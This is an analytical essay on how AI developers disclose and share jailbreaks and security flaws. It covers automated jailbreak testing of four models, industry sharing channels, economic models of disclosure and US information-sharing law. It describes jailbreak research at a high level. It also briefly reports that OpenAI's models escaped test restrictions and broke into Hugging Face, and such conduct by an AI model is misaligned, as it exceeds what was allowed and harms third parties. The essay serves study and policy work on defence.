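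Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were inexpensive to break, despite whatever their developers kept secret about them. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's automated toolkit came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish a fair amount about how their safeguards work. Four models are far too few to show that openness helps, and FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. A skilled attacker would also do better than the toolkit. Still, the results suggest that the quality of the filters matters much more than the secrecy of their design.

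Secrecy about a safeguard can harm honest customers as well. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan for a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing models. The safeguard would not be visible to users. Fable 5 would give less useful answers rather than refuse or hand over to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A customer wrongly singled out would have received worse answers without knowing there was a mistake to report. Two days after the launch, Anthropic was already calling this the "initial version" of the safeguard in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

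Most people who use a chatbot could do little with information about a flaw in its safeguards, but businesses that build on the model could restrict their own products until the flaw is fixed. Governments can test a repair independently. After the June episode, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, to share the new safeguards it builds in response, and to take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Other developers have the most to gain from this information, however, because their models may have the same weakness.

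### When the same weakness affects several models

FAR.AI used the same toolkit on all four models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker ones but none for the two stronger ones. The same families of attack can therefore work on several companies' models, but they don't work on all of them. The totals don't show how many individual jailbreaks worked on both Grok and Gemini, so they can't tell us how likely it is that a flaw one company finds in its own model also exists in a competitor's. Someone has to test each flaw on the competitor's model to find out.

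When Anthropic reviewed Amazon's finding, every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. This does not show that the jailbreak worked on the other models' safeguards, because those models may do the task without a jailbreak. If so, Fable 5's filter was blocking something attackers could get elsewhere, which makes the finding less serious.

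Whether a flaw transfers between models matters because attackers can choose the model that is cheapest to break. Suppose OpenAI finds a flaw in GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and fixes it without telling anyone, doubling the cost of breaking that model. An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack can still break Grok for $24. If Grok has the same flaw and OpenAI shares its fix, xAI can use it to make Grok more expensive to break too. Sharing the fix matters less against attackers who need the most capable model, since a weaker one may be no use to them.

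Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack with a known defence, and other developers were already using those defences in their products. The companies with the weakest safeguards could therefore improve them a good deal without receiving anyone's secret jailbreaks. Private sharing would matter more for the new attacks that companies with the strongest safeguards find in their own models, but FAR.AI's toolkit was not built to discover new attacks.

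### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Developers recognised this problem early. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers needed a process for telling one another about significant risks and their mitigations, and said Anthropic was piloting one with other laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, launched in July 2023, had the job of building a permanent process. Before it had a formal agreement, it alerted researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

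The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all of the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025. The Forum now has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The voluntary agreement lets them share information about flaws in frontier models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

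The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. A company may use a jailbreak shared by a competitor to test its own model, strengthen its filters or create training data that closes a known safety gap. Legal arrangements protect members' intellectual property and are meant to keep the exchange within antitrust law.

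The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols with one another. The repositories suggest that companies will give competitors whole collections of working jailbreaks if a contract controls their use, which is far more than anyone proposes they publish. The Forum has also used this channel to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either research or an attack.

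Outsiders can verify very little of this. The update gives no number of flaws shared, no repair times and no example of a safeguard that improved, so readers can't tell whether a member contributed hundreds of jailbreaks or none. The Forum has reasons for caution, since it believes that companies stop sharing if they expect it to bring penalties, lawsuits or a loss to competitors. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. The Forum could still publish a yearly total of flaws shared without running into these problems.

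A larger weakness is that the channel doesn't reach developers outside the Forum. These include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose model Grok was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests, and the leading Chinese developers. The Forum plans a trial with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies. The trial would do the most good if it started with the companies whose safeguards are weakest, although members may also trust those companies least with a collection of working attacks.

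### What outside finders complain about

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, set out the complaints of outside researchers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They object to missing reporting channels, confidentiality terms and companies that grade reports about themselves.

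Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI gave for such reports, with redacted evidence that Grok had provided instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but participants must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement.

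Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals dangerous biological information. Participants may not discuss their findings without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the flaws, and may not describe its classifiers. By contrast, Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets finders warn other companies. Its ordinary security bounty also lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

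Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure after the June suspension. The subject matter may explain some of it, since details of a cyber flaw can help people defend their systems, while a recipe for extracting biological instructions has almost no defensive use. But the danger of releasing details doesn't explain why a researcher isn't allowed to say even that a flaw existed and that the company has fixed it. The confidentiality terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell another company that its model has the same flaw.

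They object to the grading because companies have an incentive to understate a flaw. Kovacs describes one outsider's claim to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. That may well be correct. In the Amazon case, the company's view that the finding wasn't serious had some outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris saw a copy of the findings and judged that the prompts supported defensive security work. In most disputes, though, no independent expert has read the evidence.

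These complaints don't apply equally to flaws found by a developer's own staff. An employee who discovers a jailbreak knows which team to tell, so the lack of a reporting form is no obstacle. Confidentiality is a bigger problem. An outsider can refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement and then publish the flaw, as some do, but an employee who did so would probably lose their job. Grading is the most serious problem, because when staff both find and rate a flaw, nobody outside the developer can object to the rating.

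Many internal findings also come from automated testing. OpenAI improved the filters for GPT-5.6 to cover universal jailbreaks that its own automated attackers had found. For Astra, it also used new training methods to make the model more robust, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can see the improved score but not the flaws OpenAI found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would grade jailbreaks and alert every affected company, but it would take its reports from users and outside researchers, so it would learn of OpenAI's automated discoveries only if OpenAI chose to send them. They also ask the Forum to publish how much its members use its channel, which is more relevant to these flaws.

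The June episode has given companies another reason to stay silent, one that has little to do with attackers. A report about a bypass that Anthropic considers minor led to customers losing access to its newest models for nearly three weeks. Staff who find a similar bypass in their own product will know that a candid report to the government could have the same result.

### What the published safeguard reports reveal

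Companies already publish more about their safeguards than one would expect from the argument for secrecy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, outlines the design of the cyber filters. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and protections. A probe screens all traffic by monitoring activity inside the model. If it flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a separate AI model examines it, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. The card also describes in general terms where the training data came from and which kinds of misuse it emphasises. In another post, Anthropic listed dozens of activities that Fable 5's filters are meant to block or allow.

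The system card's account of flaws is harder to interpret, because the number of breaks depends on whether the tester or the company decides what counts. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It did report 11 "candidate breaks", but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows.

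Anthropic also states that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak rated critical, the highest of its five severity levels, but it could have found any number of less severe ones. The company has published an outline of the design, which advocates of secrecy treat as the sensitive part. Briefly disclosing that the second filter had failed in a particular way, and that the company had since retrained it, would tell attackers little beyond what they can already read.

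### Reporting a flaw without the recipe

A useful report needs a common measure of severity, and Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for cyber jailbreaks. Raters consider how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily somebody could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the last. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is level 0 whatever its other scores. Raters can raise the final level if it seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

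This scale could underrate flaws that developers find in their own models. A jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a company would help to lower the rating of its own flaws by keeping them secret. The scale also compares a jailbroken model with tools that are already available. If raters counted competitors' jailbroken models among those tools, a flaw shared by four companies' models could look minor to each company, because attackers could get the same help from the other three. Rating the flaw once for all the affected models would avoid this.

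With a rating agreed, a company could describe most jailbreaks without including a prompt, a transcript or any instructions:

| Item | What the company would report | Who could use it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | The area of misuse, and whether the jailbreak is universal or narrow | Everyone, once the company has reduced the flaw |
| Severity | The score for each question, and who did the scoring | Governments and other developers at once, the public later |
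| Affected layer | Refusal training, a filter, account monitoring or a limit on agents | Other developers at once, the public after the repair |
| Transfer | Which other models somebody tested, and whether the flaw appeared | The affected developers first |
| Mitigation | What the company changed, how much it now blocks and how many harmless requests it stops | Other developers at once, the public after the repair |

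Other developers may sometimes need the full instructions for a jailbreak to check their own models, and the Forum's agreement already lets members share them. For companies outside the Forum, an institute that tests many models could run the jailbreak and tell each developer only whether its model failed. Companies would then have less need to test competitors' models, which might break those developers' usage policies, since these generally forbid probing for harmful outputs.

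The public would need less detail than this. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks off the CVE list, and a separate public entry for each jailbreak an automated attacker finds would be useless anyway. Developers could instead publish totals by type and severity, along with the median time to repair and the share of flaws that affected other companies' models. People could then see whether a developer finds its worst flaws early and fixes them quickly, while attackers would learn almost nothing.

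Deciding when to publish would still be difficult. The public should hear about the image library's flaw once there is a patch, but a jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so a company that waited for one might never publish. It could instead commit to a threshold in advance. For example, it could publish the short report once its filters block 99% of known attempts, as Anthropic's new classifier did for Amazon's technique, or after 90 days if they still don't.

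## Competition and the commercial value of findings

A company may want to keep a finding from rivals and customers as well as attackers. Rivals can use the information without paying for it, and customers who read about a flaw may switch to a competitor. But a finding can also bring in money or praise, so commercial interest sometimes favours disclosure.

### Four motives

Free-riding discourages companies from searching for flaws. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its search of the Linux kernel, and every competitor that runs Linux will get the repaired code for free. But once a company has found such a bug, free-riding is a weak reason to hide it. The company has already spent the money, and it usually wants the maintainers to fix the bug so that it doesn't have to maintain its own patched copy. Free-riding matters more for findings about safeguards, because a collection of jailbreaks and the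 filters that stop them could save a competitor months of work.

Fear for its reputation makes a company quieter about its own flaws, and may tempt it to expose a competitor's.

A company that sells security tools benefits when people hear how many flaws its models find, so it has reason to publish the totals. But if it also sells early fixes, it has reason to give the details to customers before anyone else.

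A company that wants credit has a reason to report bugs in other people's software publicly and under its own name. It has less reason to take part in pooled disclosure. Its own dashboard carries its brand, whereas a clearinghouse might merge its report with four others or reveal that someone else found the bug first.

### Two models of sharing between companies

Economists examined these incentives long before AI models could find bugs. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each want to protect one set of data. Each company chooses how much to spend on security, *x*, and passes on a fraction of what it learns, *θ*. The first company's expected cost is

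*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

where *P* is the probability of a breach and *L*₁ is what a breach would cost. Spending by either company makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The model deliberately leaves out rivalry, so neither company gains when the other suffers a breach.

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then needs to spend only about $6.7 million, because it receives about $3.3 million worth of information from the other. Both are as safe as before and spend a third less.

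Suppose that the first company stops sharing but still receives its partner's information. The partner must again spend $10 million, half of which benefits the first company, so the first company can cut its own spending to $5 million. The partner gets nothing in return for sharing, so it has no reason to continue. If it stops too, both companies will again spend $10 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when companies can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its own choice, is no sharing at all.

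Sharing can make companies safer as well as save them money. Under another of the paper's formulas, a company that would lose 100 in a breach and receives one unit of shared information cuts its own security spending from 9 to about 6, yet its chance of a breach falls from 10% to about 7%. Under a third formula, companies cut their spending so much that breaches become slightly more likely, although their total costs still fall.

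Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that competition can encourage companies to share security information. In their model, two companies with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost", because customers may hear about the company's breaches and buy less, but it also makes customers more confident in the rival's product.

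Sharing security findings with a rival can be profitable because it increases demand for the rival's product. The rival then raises its price, which lets the company that shared charge more too. The more easily customers switch between the two products, the more each company gains from weaker price competition, and the more it shares.

A simplified version shows what matters. If the leakage cost is *k* times the square of the amount shared, and both companies invest *t* in security, the amount each one shares is

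*s* = *b*₂*dt* / (4*kb*₁)

Here *b*₂ measures how readily customers switch to the rival when a company raises its price, *b*₁ measures how many of its own sales the company loses, and *d* measures how much shared information increases demand for the recipient's product. Companies therefore share more when *b*₂ or *d* is higher, and less when leaks are more damaging. If *d* is negative, for instance because customers hear about the exchange and decide that no chatbot is safe, neither company shares anything. In the full model, larger companies share more, and sharing by one company encourages the other to share and invest more.

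Leakage costs were a real concern when Gal-Or and Ghose were writing. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT/CC, claiming that CERT/CC had passed the firm's vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

Neither model fits frontier AI developers well. Gordon and colleagues leave out the rivalry that worries these companies. Gal-Or and Ghose include it, and in their model a company can lose customers when its rival invests more in security. But they don't consider that the information a company shares could also draw customers away by making its rival safer. That could be the biggest drawback of sharing for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models withstood FAR.AI's automated attacks while Grok and Gemini did not. If either company gave its best defences to xAI, it would lose a selling point. The price effect may also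 be weak in a market where companies compete heavily on what their models can do. Where it does occur, customers pay more, which is awkward for companies that already have to keep their exchanges within antitrust law.

Economic models can help identify when competition encourages AI developers to share security flaws. Developers have more reason to share if a failure at one company would drive customers away from the whole industry, and less if those customers would mostly go to a rival.

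### What flaws did to software companies' share prices

The best-known measurement of reputational harm is old and concerns conventional software. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) collected 146 vulnerability announcements from newspapers and sources such as CERT/CC, covering 18 listed vendors over more than five years. They used an event study, a standard method that compares a share's movement around a piece of news with the movement otherwise expected.

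On the day a flaw was announced, the vendor lost an average of about 0.63% of its market value, or $0.86 billion. These figures imply an average market value of more than $130 billion, so a few very large vendors must account for much of the dollar loss. The fall was about 0.8 percentage points larger if the vendor had no patch ready, and about 0.75 points larger if the flaw could expose confidential data. Severe flaws also caused larger falls than minor ones.

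Vendors' share prices fell no further when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did. A vendor therefore had little to gain in the stock market from finding and announcing a flaw itself. It might avoid the loss altogether by repairing the flaw unnoticed, but if it expected the flaw to become public anyway, it did best to have a patch ready first.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary CVE record today. Newspapers choose flaws that seem important, and most flaws never reach them. Investors in 2026 also see thousands of new records every month. The study measured immediate losses, so it can't show whether customers left or whether the shares soon recovered.

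Companies have sometimes tried to use this effect against their competitors. Telang and Wattal cite a 2004 Wall Street Journal report that software vendors were looking for flaws in rivals' products to influence those rivals' share prices. One security vendor issued an alert about Check Point's firewall on the day Check Point usually held its annual US investor conference.

Some analysts suspected a commercial motive in June 2026, after Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 reached US officials. Fortune (2026) quoted one who said that Amazon, which sells rival models through its Bedrock platform, "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group, a research firm, added that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models and wouldn't be hurt much if the leader had a setback. This is speculation, and Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic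 first. Still, when companies report flaws in one another's models, the recipient and the public will sometimes question their motives.

### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented numbers shows how credit and embarrassment can change a company's decision. Suppose that sharing a finding lowers a company's payoff by 2, through staff time and lost advantage, and raises its rival's by 3. If both companies share, each gains 1 overall. If neither shares, both get 0. If only one shares, it loses 2 and its rival gains 3.

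Each company does better by withholding, whatever the other does. Withholding yields 3 instead of 1 if the rival shares, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival withholds. Both companies therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 1 if both shared.

We now add a private gain, *g*, that a company gets only if it shares. Credit for finding a bug makes *g* positive, while embarrassment makes it negative. The table shows one company's result.

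| What the company does | If the rival shares | If the rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 3 | 0 |
| Shares, with no private gain (*g* = 0) | 1 | −2 |
| Shares and gets credit (*g* = 2.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Shares and is embarrassed (*g* = −1) | 0 | −3 |

Sharing is the better choice for a developer, whatever its rival does, if the credit it receives raises its private gain, *g*, above 2. At *g* = 2, the gain exactly offsets what the developer loses by sharing. If sharing causes embarrassment instead, it is never the better choice.

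Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes do better. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, and then never shares again. Withholding brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, while sharing brings 1 in every round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of another round. That total reaches 3 when *p* is two thirds, so companies that expect to keep dealing with each other could go on sharing even without credit.

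However, this only works if each company can tell when the other has withheld something. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have dealt with one another for years, but none can see a jailbreak that a competitor's staff found and kept secret. Repetition doesn't help when *g* is −1, because the companies then get 0 even if both share.

The game also leaves out everyone except the two companies. A hospital that runs the flawed image library gains from a report no matter which company sends it, but neither company's total includes that gain.

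### Why other people's flaws get more publicity

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws Claude finds in open-source projects, and OpenAI announced 948 in the Linux kernel. Neither appears to publish a similar running count of the flaws its staff find in its own products. The game offers a simple explanation, since a company looks skilled when it finds somebody else's bug but may look careless when it finds its own.

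But the imbalance could exist even if nobody cared about reputation. Maintainers and users have to act on a bug in a library, whereas nobody outside OpenAI has to act on a bug that OpenAI has already fixed on its own servers. A better test would cover only software that people install. If AI companies published the flaws their staff found in their own coding tools as promptly and in as much detail as they publish flaws in other people's, embarrassment would be a poor explanation. If they kept reporting as many bugs to maintainers when they couldn't announce totals, the desire for credit would also be a poor explanation.

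Some companies publicise their own flaws. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla then fixed, according to *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies*. This suggests that admitting a flaw isn't always embarrassing. A long list of repaired bugs can make a company look diligent, so *g* may be positive for its own flaws too, as long as it has already fixed them.

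OpenAI has also published an account of a serious failure. In July 2026 its models got round the restrictions in an internal test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. TechInformed reported that OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research released an independent assessment. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's report is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because the company could not have kept the break-in secret. Hugging Face knew about it and had reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

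The strongest evidence would be a prompt, detailed report of a serious flaw that the company found itself, that no outsider knew about, and that no rule required it to disclose. If the company made such reports regularly, its behaviour would be hard to reconcile with the game's prediction for *g* = −1.

### Early access to models and fixes

Companies also have to decide who gets protection first. In 2026 they gave selected organisations early access to the models that find flaws and, in some schemes, to the fixes.

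In April, Anthropic initially limited Mythos to chosen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could search their own products for security flaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). OpenAI offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber model only to the most trusted customers in a verification programme, including the security firm CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. Runtime, a newsletter about business technology, called the result a "cybersecurity caste system". It predicted that large vendors would build products with knowledge gained "inside the clubhouse", giving them a huge head start over smaller competitors.

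Restricting a model can also benefit its developer. Fortune (2026) suggested in April that Anthropic's unusual decision to do so could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic was then valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares. A commercial benefit doesn't make the safety reason false. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI defends releasing these abilities only to trusted defenders as a way to give them an advantage over attackers.

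Access has since widened. By June, about 200 organisations could use Mythos, including new ones in power, water and healthcare. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, its programme of cyber models and tools. The wider access answers part of Runtime's complaint, but a small security firm still needs the developer's approval. Even with approval, it may be unable to use the model in the products it sells. Saini, writing for OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, points out in *Security and Vendor response* that approval for OpenAI's more capable cyber models may not extend to customer-facing services.

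Early access to fixes is more contentious, because the software being fixed is so widely used. Chainguard's Athena gives coalition members patched versions of open-source packages before the flaws become public. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells subscriptions to fixes for the older versions that many large organisations still run, and at launch its most exclusive tier was open only to financial firms. OpenUK objects that companies are now repairing "a public commons" first for those who can pay. For example, a bank might have a patched copy of the volunteers' image library while a hospital using the same code doesn't know about the flaw.

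The best defence of giving members patches early is that publishing a patch helps attackers at once, while most users take much longer to install it. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a library and each needs ten days to install a fix. If they all get the patch on the day it becomes public, all 1,000 are exposed during those ten days. If 300 of them are members and get it ten days earlier, only 700 are exposed. Saini concedes that this reasoning is "not obviously wrong".

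That head start leaves the other 700 organisations worse off, however. They are just as exposed after publication as before, and they have waited ten extra days during which somebody else might find the flaw. The members' patched version can also reveal the flaw, because anyone who obtains a copy, perhaps by breaking into a single member, can compare it with the old code just as they would a public patch. The head start therefore becomes riskier as the scheme gains customers.

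The defence also justifies giving some organisations early access, but it doesn't justify choosing them by subscription. An internet company that can block attacks on thousands of small websites is a better early recipient than a bank that will protect only itself. OpenAI's plan after the PHP flaws fits the argument better than a subscription does, because it selects recipients by the protection they can provide.

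Subscriptions pay for work that might not otherwise happen, such as adapting a fix to an old version of a program, which is tedious and attracts few volunteers. IBM and Red Hat announced $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers for Lightwell, and Red Hat promises to send its fixes back to the original projects. But a seller of early fixes has a reason to let the public wait, since a longer head start is worth more to its customers.

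OpenUK suggests two measures that would show whether this is happening: the time between a member receiving a fix and the same fix appearing in the public project, and the share of findings that ever lead to a public fix. No vendor published either figure, so nobody outside the schemes can tell how much earlier paying customers receive fixes than the public does.

### Free services and the August open letter

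AI companies also offer free help. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is free for maintainers, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet sends engineers to open-source projects. More than 30 projects, including the programming languages Python and Go, had signed up for Patch the Planet when OpenUK reviewed it. Saini considered it the only part of OpenAI's effort that directly strengthened maintainers rather than the businesses that use their code, but thought it was small compared with the commercial tiers.

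On 27 August 2026, the day after OpenAI released its report on the Hugging Face attack, a large group of companies published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months and called for a joint response. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, banks and security firms (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). TechInformed later put the number of signatories at more than 150.

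The letter calls on frontier AI companies to provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical support, especially for poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure. It also calls on them to invest in "private disclosure" and verified fixes, and to share tools and threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers. It doesn't mention sending findings to Gold Eagle or any other clearinghouse.

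TechInformed noted that the signatories accepted no deadlines, binding requirements or spending targets. Signing therefore changes none of the payoffs in the game, and a company that had reason to withhold a finding before signing still has that reason afterwards. Some signatories also used the occasion to promote their products. 1Password, for example, pointed to its existing tools for giving AI agents access to systems without revealing passwords.

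OpenAI made a more concrete promise a week later in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, and aimed for defenders to use it within six months. Those eligible include water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

The subsidy could help organisations that can't afford a subscription, but because it is measured in access to OpenAI's own products, it may cost the company much less than $1 billion. It also introduces new users to those products, and its announcement promoted more than 35 commercial products and services from OpenAI's partners. OpenAI didn't say how much of the support would go to maintainers, who need people to review and merge fixes as well as models to write them.

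## What the law protects, requires and leaves uncertain

A company with good commercial reasons to share a finding may still hold it back because its lawyers fear that somebody will use the report against it. Congress tried to reduce that fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies that share certain security information with one another or with the government. Lawyers often call the Act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.

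### What the 2015 Act covers

The Act protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A "defensive measure" is something, such as a patch, that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability without breaking into or damaging other people's systems.

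Both terms depend on two others, which the U.S. Code (2017) defines. A security vulnerability is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help somebody defeat a security control. A security control is a protection against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. Congress moved these definitions to another part of the code in 2022 but kept the wording.

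A company qualifies for protection only if it shares for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system or its data. It must also remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. Removing this information is easy for a bug in an image library but harder for a jailbreak that staff found in a customer's chat logs.

If a company meets these conditions, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for sharing or receiving the information. But the immunity covers only sharing and receiving. If thieves use a bug in a company's product to steal a hospital's records, the patients can still sue over the bug.

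The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* also lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, however, the Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. OpenAI could therefore tell Google about a bug in a library that both companies use, but the exemption probably wouldn't cover an agreement to delay their next models until they had fixed the bug.

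Exchanging technical details carried little antitrust risk even before the Act. In 2014, the federal antitrust authorities said that well-designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise concerns, a statement cited in the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024).

Further protections apply when the government receives the information. Under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, agencies must withhold it from anyone who files a public-records request. The company keeps its trade-secret protection and any legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. Regulators can't use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules. Because this restriction covers only lawful activities, a regulator that thinks the company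 broke the law can argue that it doesn't apply.

The 2015 Act creates no duty to share, and a company is not liable for choosing not to take part. The Act also doesn't permit agencies to demand findings or to make a government contract depend on them, but it leaves in place any power to do so that another law may give them.

### Do the definitions fit AI findings?

The definitions work well for ordinary software flaws and badly for many flaws in models.

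| Finding | Does the 2015 Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the volunteers' image library | Yes | An attacker could use it to take over other people's computers |
| Bug on the developer's own servers | Yes before the fix, and probably afterwards | It threatens the data on the servers, and a description may help others who run similar systems |
| Prompt injection that makes an agent leak files | Very probably | It threatens the confidentiality of the files |
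| Jailbreak that gets help with a cyberattack | Arguably | The safeguard protects other people's systems, though indirectly |
| Jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon | Probably not | The safeguard protects people, not an information system |

The second row has some official support, because the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice say that those who may share include a publisher that finds a flaw in its own software. The Act's definition is also broader than the CVE list's, since it includes weaknesses in a process or procedure. A misconfigured private test environment could therefore qualify even though it wouldn't get a CVE number.

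The last row is doubtful for two reasons. First, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen doesn't protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system, so it is hard to call it a security control. If it isn't a security control, a jailbreak that gets around it isn't a security vulnerability. Second, a company that warned a competitor about the jailbreak would be trying to stop someone from making a weapon, which is not a cybersecurity purpose under the Act.

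A company could make a better case that the Act covers a jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code. The definition of a security control doesn't specify whose information system it must protect, so a filter that makes it harder to attack hospitals might count. The Act also covers other attributes of a "cybersecurity threat", and using a chatbot to prepare a break-in could be one. But the definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and an opponent could argue that most jailbreaks do nothing more.

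Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says there is a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he also thinks the Act would benefit from definitions for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train a copy of it.

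Sharing biological jailbreaks isn't automatically unlawful if the 2015 Act doesn't apply, so members of the Frontier Model Forum can still do it legally. But they can't count on the Act's antitrust exemption or its immunity from lawsuits, and have to manage the antitrust risk through their private agreement.

### The route matters

A company gets immunity from lawsuits for sharing with the government only if it uses certain channels. The main one is CISA's, which accepts reports through an automated system, web forms and email. Immunity also applies when a company tells its regulator about a threat or discusses an indicator it has already reported. If it reports directly to the Treasury or the NSA, the other protections apply but the immunity doesn't, even if the recipient forwards the report to CISA immediately.

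Anthropic and OpenAI shared their cryptography findings with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unless they had first reported the findings through CISA, they probably had no immunity for those conversations, though there was no obvious plaintiff.

Gold Eagle's position is less clear because Carnegie Mellon University, not CISA, runs VINCE. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes VINCE as CISA's primary disclosure tool, so a report made there might count as a report to CISA. It might also count as a report to a private university, and the Act protects such reports too. The finder would probably have immunity under either reading, but the government doesn't appear to have confirmed either.

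A company that wants the Act's protection for a report to the government should assume that the NSA may see it. Under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, indicators that reach the government through the Act must go to seven departments and offices, including the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of.

The same section lets agencies use the information only to protect systems, identify threats and vulnerabilities, respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecute certain crimes. Spying isn't on the list, so an agency that exploited a reported flaw to read a foreign minister's email would appear to break the rule. But an agency might argue that using the flaw against a terrorist's phone was a response to a specific threat of death. Under another clause, nothing in the Act affects authorised intelligence activities. No court appears to have decided how these provisions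 fit together.

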